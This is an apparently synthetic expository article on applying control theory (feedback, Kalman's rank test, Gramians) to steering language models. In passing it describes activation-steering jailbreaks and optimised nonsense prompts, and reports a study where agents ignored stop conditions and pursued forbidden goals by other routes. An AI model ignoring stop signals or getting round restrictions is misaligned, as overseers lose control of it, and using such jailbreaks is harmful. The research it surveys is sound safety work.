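# Control Theory and AI Alignment: Feedback, Controllability and Observability in Steering Trained Models

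## Basic ideas of control theory and of trained models

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to steer a changing system towards a target. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the heating on or off. Cruise control, autopilots, chemical plants and power grids use the same loop of measuring, comparing and correcting.

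Engineers used feedback control before there was a theory of it. Early steam engines had a centrifugal governor, a set of balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up and so closed the throttle. According to the textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), control became a discipline in the 1940s, influenced by electrical engineering, and a second wave of work began in the late 1950s, when spaceflight required precise control of orbits. The entry *controllability and observability* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, cites a 1960 paper by Rudolf Kalman as the founding work on both concepts. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) trace both control theory and artificial intelligence to the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. They date the recent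 surge of interaction between control theory and language models to 2023.

Developers can train a large language model to behave well most of the time, but they cannot predict its behaviour from its code. Engineers have long controlled systems that they understood only roughly. Whether their methods apply to language models depends on what in a model corresponds to the system being controlled, the input that adjusts it and the measurement of its output.

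### The vocabulary of a controlled system

The controlled system, which engineers call the "plant", is the thing being steered. Its state is the set of variables that summarize its past well enough to predict its future. Åström and Murray give the example of the planets. Anyone who knows their current positions and velocities can compute their later motion, and knowing their earlier motion adds nothing. The state therefore consists of both positions and velocities, since positions alone are not enough to predict the motion.

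A control input is anything the controller can change, such as the throttle of a car. A disturbance is an influence the controller did not choose, such as a hill. The readout is the function that turns the state into a measured quantity. It usually captures only part of the state, as when a speedometer shows a car's speed but not its position. The setpoint is the value at which the controller tries to hold the measured quantity, and the error is the difference between them.

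The simplest useful model puts these together in two lines:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here k counts time steps, x(k) is the state (a list of numbers), u(k) is the control input and y(k) is the readout. The matrix A describes how the state would evolve without input, B describes how the input enters, and C describes which combinations of the state variables the instruments measure. Applying the first line twice gives x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1). The starting state has been multiplied by A twice, the early input once and the latest input not at all, so the effect of an early mistake or correction on later states depends heavily on the properties of A.

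Åström and Murray give an example from software. An IBM e-mail server slowed down when too many requests arrived, and its administrator could limit the number of connected clients. Engineers fitted the model y(k+1) = 0.43y(k) + 0.47u(k), where u is the deviation of the limit from its normal value of 165 and y is the deviation of the number of requests being served, averaged over 60 seconds, from its normal value of 135. If the administrator raises the limit by 10 and keeps it there, the model predicts 4.7 more requests after one step, 6.7 after two, and about 8.2 in the long run. The model does not include the server's code and holds only near the operating point, but it may be enough for regulating the load there.

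When the equations of a nonlinear system are known, linearisation replaces the system near one operating point with its best linear approximation. The matrix of this approximation is the Jacobian, which contains the partial derivatives of the equations at that point.

### Why feedback matters

Take a system with a single number as its state:

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k)

The setpoint is 0. Suppose the operator believes that the system starts at 0 and so plans no input, but it actually starts at 0.01. Each step multiplies the error by 1.1, so after 50 steps it is about 1.17. A better plan would not help, because when two runs receive the same inputs, those inputs cancel in the difference between the runs, which still grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. Measuring the start ten times more accurately delays the same error by only 24 steps.

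Open-loop control uses inputs fixed in advance, while closed-loop control computes each input from measurements taken as the system runs. With the feedback rule u(k) = −0.6x(k), the system becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the error halves at each step and falls below a hundredth of its starting value after seven steps.

The closed loop also limits the effect of disturbances. If a disturbance pushes the state up by 0.01 at every step, starting from 0, the state reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps in open loop but settles at 0.02 with feedback. It does not return to 0, because the correction is proportional to the error, and with no error there would be no correction to offset the disturbance. PID control, the most common industrial design, adds terms to correct this remaining error and reduce overshoot. The operator does not need an exact model either. If the true growth factor is 1.2 instead of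 1.1, the same rule still shrinks the error by 40 per cent a step. Åström and Murray show the same robustness in a simulated cruise control, where one unchanged rule brings cars of between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms to the new speed within about five seconds.

Feedback can also make the error worse. With u(k) = −2.3x(k), the growth factor becomes −1.2, so each correction overshoots and the state swings from side to side, further every time. In this example, any multiplier between 0.1 and 2.1 brings the state back to 0. At either endpoint the error persists, and outside the range it grows. A faulty sensor causes an error that is harder to notice. If the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the rule with multiplier 0.6 settles the state at −0.06 and holds it there, because the controller receives only the reading, not x itself. This weakness will matter a good deal for language models, where the available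 readouts only roughly measure what people care about.

Some systems hardly need feedback. If the growth factor had been 0.9, the starting error of 0.01 would have shrunk to 0.00005 in 50 steps without any correction. The case for feedback is strongest where a system amplifies small errors, or where disturbances are large and hard to foresee. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable and amplified small errors, so the pilot had to correct it continuously to avoid crashing.

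Beren Millidge relies on this argument in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build or retrain their own successors. He compares much of alignment theory to trying to reach Mars by pointing a rocket in exactly the right direction at launch and never correcting its course. He agrees with the pessimists that such a plan would fail, and concludes that we should steer along the way. Whether the comparison fits depends on how errors grow from one model to the next, which Millidge lists among the open questions.

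### What a trained model consists of

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model produces the next token, for readers trained in control. An embedding map turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer is a transformer block with two parts. Attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, and a small neural network works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to its input. After the last layer, an output map assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token, the program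 appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

The numbers that the layers compute on the way are the activations. They differ from text to text. The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the layers, and they stay the same for every text once training has ended. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts them in small steps:

W(q+1) = W(q) − η ∂J/∂W

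Here q counts training steps, the loss J measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It usually uses a steering vector, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference of means as a widely used way to obtain one. This method runs the model on two sets of texts, one that shows some behaviour and one that does not, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector r is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second. Adding αr to the activation at that layer in later runs pushes the model towards the behaviour if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) builds its sets from multiple-choice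 questions, pairing each prompt with an answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and takes the activations at the letter of the answer.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The average activation is (4, 0) on benign texts and (1, 4) on toxic ones. Subtracting the toxic average from the benign one gives r = (3, −4), and dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, −0.8). Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, call the dot product of v with an activation the feature strength. It is 2.4 for the benign average and −2.6 for the toxic one. A new activation of (2, 3) has a feature strength of −1.2. If the setpoint is 0.8, the controller must add 2v, which moves the activation to (3.2, 1.4) and raises its feature strength to 0.8.

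The method is exact only for the score, not for the toxicity of the text that follows. It relies on the hypothesis that models represent features such as sentiment or refusal as roughly perpendicular directions among the activations. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that other features affect the score where the directions are not quite perpendicular, though they found the approximation good enough for steering. Two sets of texts that differ in toxicity may also differ in length or topic, and the averages include every such difference. *SteerCheck* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that steering vectors are brittle when the prompts shift and vary across models and methods.

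A vector added at the same strength to every text is an open-loop input. If the strength depends on the feature score measured in the current run, the loop is closed. Directional ablation, an older technique, already uses some feedback, because it subtracts whatever component the activation has along v, which reduces the score at that layer to zero.

### Alignment, and two terms that sound like control theory

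Alignment means the match between what a model does and what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations that nobody has tested. Most control-theoretic work on language models addresses narrower goals. Skifstad and colleagues, for instance, test their controller on reducing toxicity, improving truthfulness, bringing out chosen concepts and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse). Each of these tasks provides a quantity to measure and a direction in which to push it.

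Jailbreaking is the exception on that list, but it uses the same formula that others use to make models safer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method subtracts the average activation on harmful prompts from the average on harmless ones, then adds the difference while the model reads a harmful request, so that the model answers as if the request were harmless. Control theory takes the setpoint as given, and a controller that tracks its setpoint perfectly is only as well aligned as the setpoint and the readout are.

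"AI control" is the name of a separate research programme about containment. It assumes that a model may be working against its operators, and it uses restricted permissions, monitoring by other models and human checks on suspicious actions so that even a hostile model could do little damage. Some of these measures involve feedback in the engineer's sense, but the programme does not depend on state equations or setpoints.

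The older phrase "control problem" comes from the debate about superintelligence and refers to the problem of how people could keep command of a machine far more capable than themselves. Discussions of this problem sometimes use ideas from control theory. In the forum discussion of *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable*, one participant argues that aligning a machine's effects on the world requires loops that detect and correct errors, and that a finite set of sensors can never measure all the ways the machine and the world interact. Control theory has tools for examining such claims about readouts once somebody has described the system mathematically.

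Perrier's position paper *Out of Control* (2025) urges AI safety researchers to adopt formal control theory in this strict sense. It describes many current methods as practical and inventive but says they lack formal guarantees, worst-case robustness and any account of how they behave when combined.

### Four candidates for the controlled system

The definitions above leave open which part of a language model to treat as the system, and researchers have made at least four different choices.

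| Controlled system | State | One tick of the clock | Control input | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of one forward pass | Activations at the current layer | One layer | A vector added to the activations | Feature strength at that layer |
| Text or conversation as it grows | All tokens so far | One token | Tokens inserted by the controller | The most recent tokens, or a score computed from them |
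| Weights during training | All the weights | One training step | The change made to the weights | Loss, or results on a test |
| Series of successive models | The current model | One new version | Retraining, editing, or a pause | Evaluations and inspection of internals |

**The layers of one forward pass.** Skifstad and colleagues write one step as z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k), where φₖ is the k-th transformer block and u(k) is the added vector. They take only the last token's activation as the state, so the state has d numbers regardless of the text's length, and they treat the earlier tokens as fixed. This candidate is closest to the textbook form because its state is a vector of real numbers and its input is added to that state.

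A model's stack of layers differs from the textbook system in two ways. First, introductory theory mostly assumes that the same law applies at every time step, whereas each layer has its own weights, so the map changes with depth, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out. Control theory can handle this by letting the matrix A vary with k. Second, the stack is finite, which is harder to deal with. Many classical results concern long-run behaviour, but a model that runs 22 layers once has only 22 steps. A loop that halves the error at each layer would remove practically all of it by the end, but one that removes 5 per cent per layer would leave almost a third, even though the textbook calls both stable. Some models do use their layers more than once. *Steering a Loop*, a blog post, describes an openly available model called Nanbeige4.2-3B that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 passes in all.

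*Chaos in reason* also tracks the newest token's activation at a single layer as the model generates text, which gives a much longer series. But that activation alone is not a full state, because attention also draws on earlier tokens, so two texts with the same activation at that point could still continue differently.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treat the whole growing token sequence as the state. At each step, the controller either appends a token or lets the model generate one. The readout is the last r tokens. The paper uses this set-up to study reachable sets, which contain the outputs that some allowed prompt can produce, and it rules out the trivial solution in which the controller types the desired output itself.

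Bhargava and colleagues list three differences from classical systems. State and time are discrete; the state grows instead of keeping a fixed size; and the input and the model take turns adding tokens, whereas an engine responds to the throttle and its own momentum at the same time. Sentences can't be scaled and added like vectors, so the matrices A and B don't apply. Because the text only grows, it never returns to an earlier state, so a readout such as a toxicity score can settle down, but the state itself can't. Generation is also usually random, but Bhargava and colleagues avoid this by always choosing the most probable token.

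In a conversation, whether a message is a control input or a disturbance also depends on who is steering. The user's messages are disturbances for a company that writes the standing instructions at the top of a chat, but they are the control input for a user trying to get round those instructions.

During training, the weights follow a very simple law of motion. The new weights are the old weights plus a change, W(q+1) = W(q) + u(q), and gradient descent is one rule for choosing u. In the linear model, A and B would both be the identity matrix. The difficulty is in the readout, because behaviour depends on billions of weights in a way that no one can write down in usable form, and any test samples only a small part of that behaviour. The feedback loop also ends when training does, so the weights are no longer corrected while the model is used in new situations.

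The literature seems to disagree about whether training is feedback because time can be counted in training steps or in layers. Nosrati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a control loop with the model as the system and the learning algorithm as the controller. This is right if time is counted in training steps, since the weights are then the state and every update responds to measured errors. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call the training of a neural network an open-loop design problem, which is right if time is counted in layers. The activations are then the state, and the weights are an input that is fixed before the text arrives.

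**Successive models.** In Millidge's essay, each time step is a round of self-improvement, after which developers examine the new model and correct it before allowing the next round. His sensors are evaluations, adversarial testing and tools for reading a model's internals. His actuators include further training, steering vectors and direct edits to the weights. He requires only that an actuator reliably move the system in the intended direction; its effects may otherwise be nonlinear and poorly understood. He also wants a target defined precisely enough to compute how far a model is from it, which no one yet has for alignment as a whole.

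This candidate fits textbook control theory least well. A new version may have a different architecture, so the list of numbers describing it may not be the same length as the old model's. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* objected that control theory tends to assume continuous variables, while self-improvement proceeds by finite changes, and even a small change could make a large difference. The same reader warned that new capabilities may appear at thresholds, in which case a trend measured over earlier versions could badly mislead whoever is steering the next one.

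## What controllability means for a trained model

Before designing a controller for any of these four systems, an engineer would want to know its reachable set, which contains every state that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state. A system is controllable if every state of interest is reachable from every starting state. Both definitions also work for outputs, with readout values in place of whole states. Both depend on which inputs are allowed, and this varies widely across studies of language models.

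### Kalman's rank test

For a linear system, one calculation settles the matter. Starting from 0, the state after n steps is

x(n) = Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0)

so the inputs can push the state only along the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. If the state has n variables, waiting longer adds no new direction, because Aⁿ is always a combination of the lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). Kalman's test puts these columns side by side in one matrix, [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that its columns span all n dimensions.

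Take A = [[0.9, 0.3], [0, 1.1]]. Without any input, the two state variables follow these rules:

x₁(k+1) = 0.9x₁(k) + 0.3x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 1.1x₂(k)

The second variable grows by 10 per cent a step and feeds into the first. If the input acts only on the first variable, then B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.9, 0). These two columns point in the same direction, so the rank is 1. No input affects x₂, so any error in it keeps growing. The controller can still hold x₁ at exactly 0 with the rule u = −0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂, and a display of x₁ alone would then show no error.

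If the input acts on the second variable instead, B = (0, 1) and AB = (0.3, 1.1). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the controller can steer both variables. It steers x₂ directly and x₁ through the coupling. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps, it applies 3.33 and then −3.67. The first input raises x₂, which then raises x₁ through the coupling, and the second input brings x₂ back to 0.

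The state will not stay at (1, 0), though, because x₁ drops to 0.9 one step later whatever the input. The controller can hold the system still only at states where x₂ is a third of x₁. Kalman's definition of controllability requires only that the controller can drive the system to a state, not that it can keep it there.

The test also shows only whether a system is controllable, not how large the inputs must be. If the coupling were 0.003 instead of 0.3, the rank would still be 2, but the two inputs would have to be 333 and −367, a range few real actuators have.

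### Prompts as control inputs

Text has no matrices A and B, so researchers who treat prompts as inputs have to work from the definitions. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts, where the state is the window of most recent tokens. Because generation is usually random, almost any sequence has some tiny chance of appearing, so it isn't enough for the target to be possible. They therefore call a model controllable only if the right input produces the target almost surely.

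Soatto and colleagues also limit the targets to "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that somebody could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states, nearly all of them gibberish.

In an idealised conversation where the user and the bot write alternate tokens, the user chooses their own tokens, so the difficulty is getting the bot to write the ones in between. Soatto and colleagues prove that control over the last few tokens requires the bot's next-token function to be surjective, meaning that for every possible token, some earlier text makes the bot write it. They also prove that a stronger condition is sufficient. The user can control the last few tokens if changing one particular earlier token, with all the others fixed, makes the bot write every possible next token exactly once.

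The stronger condition is unlikely to hold for a real model. In a long passage about French rivers, a single swap won't be enough to make the model produce whichever word in the vocabulary we choose. Soatto and colleagues assume something similar for meanings instead of tokens. They call this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and say that current experiments can't properly test it. Their own experiments examine a different assumption, that a language model can also be used to score the meaning of whole sentences. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable therefore depends on a postulate they have not tested.

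Bhargava and colleagues objected to the restriction to meaningful text because it leaves out strange inputs that matter in practice. Attackers have used computer-optimised strings of nonsense to get models to produce objectionable content. Bhargava and colleagues' own definition allows any string and is statistical. It uses a dataset of pairs, each containing a starting text and a desired output. A model is k-ε controllable on this dataset if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the desired output.

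They also prove a limit for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens it attends to, so it splits into a part from the fixed text and a part from the controller's tokens. To hit a target exactly, the controller's part must cancel whatever the fixed text contributes at right angles to the target. But k controller tokens can contribute at most kγ, where γ depends on the fixed text, the largest singular values of the layer's weight matrices and the size of the token vectors. If the fixed text contributes 12 units at right angles and γ is 2, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can reach the target. Six tokens might be enough, but the theorem can only show that a target is unreachable. It also covers only one layer rather than a whole model.

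For each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, Bhargava and colleagues searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make the true next token the model's top prediction. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023 or earlier, and found such a prompt in over 97 per cent of cases. A second test used 25 passages and, for each, the 75 next tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. At least 85 per cent of these were reachable in every model.

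Targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary were much harder to reach, and Falcon-7b reached only 46 per cent of them. Among those it reached, prompt length had little to do with how unlikely the token had been. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer prompt tokens. All these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no suitable prompt exists.

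The number of possible prompts helps explain the high figures. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of 10 tokens and only 65,536 possible next tokens. This surplus of prompts disappears with longer outputs. There are about 10⁹⁶ sequences of 20 tokens, and if the model always picks its top choice, each prompt yields only one of them. Prompts of 10 tokens therefore miss almost all 20-token outputs, whatever the model. Most of the missed outputs are gibberish, which partly justifies Soatto and colleagues' decision to count only meaningful targets.

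### Controlling a property of the text

Users usually want an answer that is polite, short or free of abuse, rather than one specific token. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured control over such properties. Its system is a conversation in which each turn is one time step, the user's messages are the inputs, and the readout is a score such as the formality of the latest answer.

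They treat the model as a black box and estimate its reachable set by sampling. First they divide the scale into N bins, since hitting a score of exactly 0.333 would be too much to ask. Then they run the conversation m times with randomly chosen requests and note which bins the scores land in. A bin that each run hits with probability p escapes all m runs with probability (1−p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing any that has probability p or more is at most N(1−p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the number of runs must satisfy

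m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1−p)

and be no smaller than N. With 10 bins and p and δ both at 0.05, this gives 104 runs. In a check on one model, about 40 would have been enough.

Controllability requires the same scores to be reachable from different starts, so Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure for many opening texts and keep only the score bins that appear every time. With their settings, they need at least 57 openings to estimate the scores that 90 per cent of openings can reach. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it holds only for the chosen openings, readout and distribution of requests.

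In the formality test, the user asks for a story with a given formality between 0 and 100 per cent. After each attempt, the user reports the score and says whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the three small models covered the whole scale within five turns without examples in the prompt, but two did with five examples. The table shows the share of the requested range that each model could reach from at least 90 per cent of openings, after five turns and with five examples.

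| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100 per cent | Not all | All | All |
| An even or an odd number | Not all | All | Not all |
| Length of a string, 1 to 10 characters | At most 80% | At most 80% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

No model did well on every task, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B covered the formality scale but failed the even-odd test. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it also failed that test, which requires both kinds of number to be reachable from nearly every opening.

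A model that can produce every value of an attribute also may not produce the value a user requests. Two image generators covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and obtained saturation was below 0.1. Some input produced each level, but asking for a level did not reliably produce it.

Feedback helped less than an engineer might hope. When the models were told both the target and the score of their last attempt, they often overshot instead of settling on the target. Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality scale. But with no examples in the prompt, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Leading commercial models would probably do better on such simple tasks, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test any.

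These results look far worse than those of Bhargava and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Bhargava and colleagues used an optimiser to search for any string that produced a single target token for one particular passage. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests, scored a property of the whole answer, and required success from nearly every opening. Before running the formality test, they checked by hand that some input produced the extreme scores. The missing values were therefore reachable in Bhargava's sense, but the models did not produce them when asked. Cheng's kind of result is more relevant to developers who need a model to follow instructions, and Bhargava's to those who worry about attackers.

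### When any vector may be added at any layer

Access to the activations makes formal controllability trivial. If the added vector u(k) in the layer-by-layer description, z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k), may be any vector at all, the controller reaches any target z* in one step by choosing

u(k) = z* − φₖ(z(k))

In the linear model this corresponds to B = I, the identity matrix, which has full rank, so the system is controllable whatever A is. The controller simply overwrites the activation. The same argument would work for an untrained network with random weights, so proving controllability this way gives no information about the model.

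The usual steering method is much more restricted. It adds a multiple of one fixed direction at each layer, so the controller chooses one number per layer. GPT-2-large has 36 layers and activations with 1,280 entries. In the linear approximation, 36 numbers can shift the final activation in at most 36 independent directions, far fewer than the 1,280 needed to pass Kalman's test. The same model can therefore be trivially controllable or not controllable, depending on what the controller may add. Failing the test may not matter to someone who only wants to move one feature score.

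The more useful questions are how large an input the controller needs and whether the model still behaves coherently in the state it reaches. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that it does. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one activation at a given position, so the activations that text can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a steering vector, whether random or the usual difference-of-means kind, almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can. Even if a vector is built to match a prompt's activation exactly, the two almost surely differ again at the next token.

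The theorem concerns only exact equality. Shifting an activation by a billionth of its length would also make it differ from every activation a prompt can produce, yet the text would hardly ever change. The experiments are better evidence that steered states are unusual. On three open-weight models, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover a prompt from the steered activations, and also tried prompts full of worked examples. Neither method reproduced the steered activations or came close. A prompt might still produce the same behaviour as steering, because different activations can lead to the same words.

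Text can partly control a model's activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) had models write a fixed sentence about a crowded bus while instructed to bring an unrelated concept, such as bread, to mind or to keep it out. It then measured the strength of the concept's direction in the activations. Every open-weight model in the study could raise this strength on instruction or bring it down to its normal level. Overall scores for this ability ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 across 25 models and did not follow the number of parameters, unlike the coverage Cheng and colleagues measured in the Qwen family.

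### Control energy and the Gramian

Control energy measures the size of the input as the sum of the squares of all the inputs the controller applies. In the two-variable example, reaching (1, 0) takes inputs of 3.33 and −3.67, for an energy of about 24.6, while reaching (0, 1) takes a single input of 1, for an energy of 1. With the weak coupling of 0.003, the energy for (1, 0) rises to about 246,000.

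The controllability Gramian gives these costs for all targets at once. For T steps it is the matrix

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵀ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ⁻¹)ᵀ

in which the exponent T−1 counts steps and the other raised T's mean the transpose. The smallest energy that takes the state from 0 to x in T steps is xᵀW⁻¹x. For the example with two steps, W = [[0.09, 0.33], [0.33, 2.21]], with eigenvalues of 2.26 and 0.04. A unit step along an eigenvector costs 1 divided by its eigenvalue, so the hardest direction costs about 57 times as much as the easiest. Time is worth a lot here. With a third step available, the cost of reaching (1, 0) falls from 24.6 to 6.8.

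If an eigenvalue of the Gramian is exactly 0, no amount of energy moves the state in the corresponding direction, and the system is not controllable. The Gramian therefore shows whether the system is controllable, as the rank test does, and also how much energy each direction requires. For B = I, it equals the identity matrix plus terms that can only increase it, so a unit step in any direction takes at most 1 unit of energy. The more the layers amplify an early input, the less energy the step takes.

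Linear control theory applies directly to state-space language models, an alternative to transformers, because they carry information through a text with a linear recurrence. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses the controllability and observability Gramians to find parts of the state that inputs barely affect and that barely affect outputs, and deletes them during training. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the same ideas to Mamba, a well-known state-space model, to estimate which inputs most influence its internal state.

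For a transformer, researchers must first fit a linear approximation. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) did this for GPT-2-large in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, then asked how to spread a steering vector over the layers with the least energy. They estimate each layer's gain, which is how much the final feature score moves per unit of input added at that layer. The lowest-energy plan makes each layer's input proportional to its gain. Suppose two layers have gains of 1 and 3 and the score must rise by 10. Inputs of 1 and 3 achieve this with an energy of 1² + 3² = 10, while equal inputs need 12.5 and using only the first layer needs 100.

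In the real model, adding the vector equally at all layers often took two to five times the energy of the calculated plan, and adding it only at the last layer often took about ten times as much. The gains differed from task to task, so no single layer was best. Later work builds full feedback controllers, such as Skifstad and colleagues' A-LQR, on similar approximations.

In *A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models* (2025), Garg used the Gramian to study how a model changes during post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Garg fitted linear maps between the layers at four points: in the base model, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The minimum energy needed to drive the activations from start to finish rose at every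 stage. There were also fewer low-energy directions, and they had rotated, so the base model's low-energy directions were no longer the assistant's.

Engineers should therefore recompute a steering vector after each round of training. The higher energy needed to steer the model makes it harder for an outsider to undo the training by editing activations, and equally harder for an operator to correct the model that way. Energy also measures only the size of an intervention, and a small intervention can do more damage to the text's fluency than a large one.

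### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued at length about how useful a formal controllability result is. In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) modelled the human brain as a linear system. The entries of A came from brain scans and reflected the number of nerve-fibre connections between each pair of regions, and B let the input act on only one region. They computed the Gramian for every region. According to the study's preprint, *Controllability of Brain Networks* (2014), the smallest eigenvalue was always above 0, which would make the whole brain controllable from any single region. But the smallest eigenvalue averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while the largest was at least 1. The hardest direction therefore required at least 10²² times as much energy as the easiest, and Gu and colleagues concluded that control from one region would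 be extremely hard in practice.

In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017), Tu, Rocha and colleagues disputed even the formal claim. They could not distinguish the smallest eigenvalue from 0 in their calculations. They also wrote that the energy needed to control a whole symmetric network of this kind from one node grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019), in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, replied that computing eigenvalues cannot settle the matter. Some of Tu and colleagues' values were negative, which must be numerical error because a Gramian cannot have negative eigenvalues. The same objection applies to the original figure of 10⁻²³, since ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and a value that small next to a value of 1 is far below the rounding error.

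Pasqualetti and colleagues relied instead on a proof in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* (Menara, Gu and colleagues, 2017). The proof uses only the pattern of connections and shows that a network with this pattern is controllable from any one region for almost all connection strengths. Pasqualetti and colleagues accepted that control would take so much energy that brains are "practically uncontrollable from one region", and the two sides had agreed on this practical point from the start. In a rejoinder, *Brain Controllability* (2019), Suweis and colleagues still described proving control with finite energy as challenging, and pointed out that the brain model ignores the direction of the connections.

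A linear approximation of a transformer is likely to pass the rank test for controllability. Its matrices are dense and have thousands of rows, and passing means little if almost all choices of numbers pass. A computed eigenvalue near 0 may also be only rounding error. A paper that calls a language model "controllable" on these grounds is not very informative unless it also reports how much energy control requires and in which directions.

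Later brain research measured control over fewer dimensions. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* takes this approach because, as it notes, the smallest eigenvalue is mathematically correct but of little practical use when a few regions must drive many. Most steering work on language models already does the equivalent by looking at a handful of readouts instead of the full activation vector.

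Energy figures can mislead too, because they depend on the scale of the variables. In *A Data-Driven Closed-Loop Control Approach to Drive Neural State Transitions*, controllers acting on different brain regions all came about equally close to the target, but the energy they needed correlated with region size at 0.93. Larger regions varied more to begin with, so part of the difference in "controllability" was a difference in scale. Activations also differ in size between layers and between models, so one would want to know how much they had grown before reading a rise in energy like Garg's as a change in how steerable a model is.

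### Stopping a system, and who gets to steer it

In AI safety, "controllable" often has a different meaning. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, use it for a system that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain while it runs, and that otherwise does its ordinary work. They tested agents (language models that plan and use software tools) on 900 risky tasks, each with a restriction or a stop condition. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, carried on regardless in 63 per cent of cases. Two sets of add-on safeguards lowered this to 58 and 59 per cent. Agents often acknowledged the restriction, then pursued the forbidden goal another way. Li and colleagues built many of the tasks with jailbreaking techniques, so the figures partly measure resistance to manipulation as well as obedience to a stop signal.

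Neither meaning implies the other. Kalman's definition requires that some input exists for every target state, however obscure that input may be. Li and colleagues require one known input, the stop signal, to work from every state, whatever other instructions the agent has received. An agent that halts only after an obscure ten-token string has a reachable "off" state, but an operator couldn't rely on that string to stop it quickly. A machine with a dependable off switch and no other control meets Li and colleagues' requirement but not Kalman's, because nobody can steer it to any other state.

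Reachability also does not depend on who chooses the inputs. If a developer can bring a model to some state by prompting, so can any user who is allowed to send the same prompts. Soatto and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that a skilled adversary can steer a controllable chatbot. They propose giving the designer an additional input, such as hidden instructions, that pushes the conversation away from bad states before it reaches them. They also argue that a bot trained on toxic text will recognise such states better than one trained without it, so an attacker will need at least as many turns to steer it into them.

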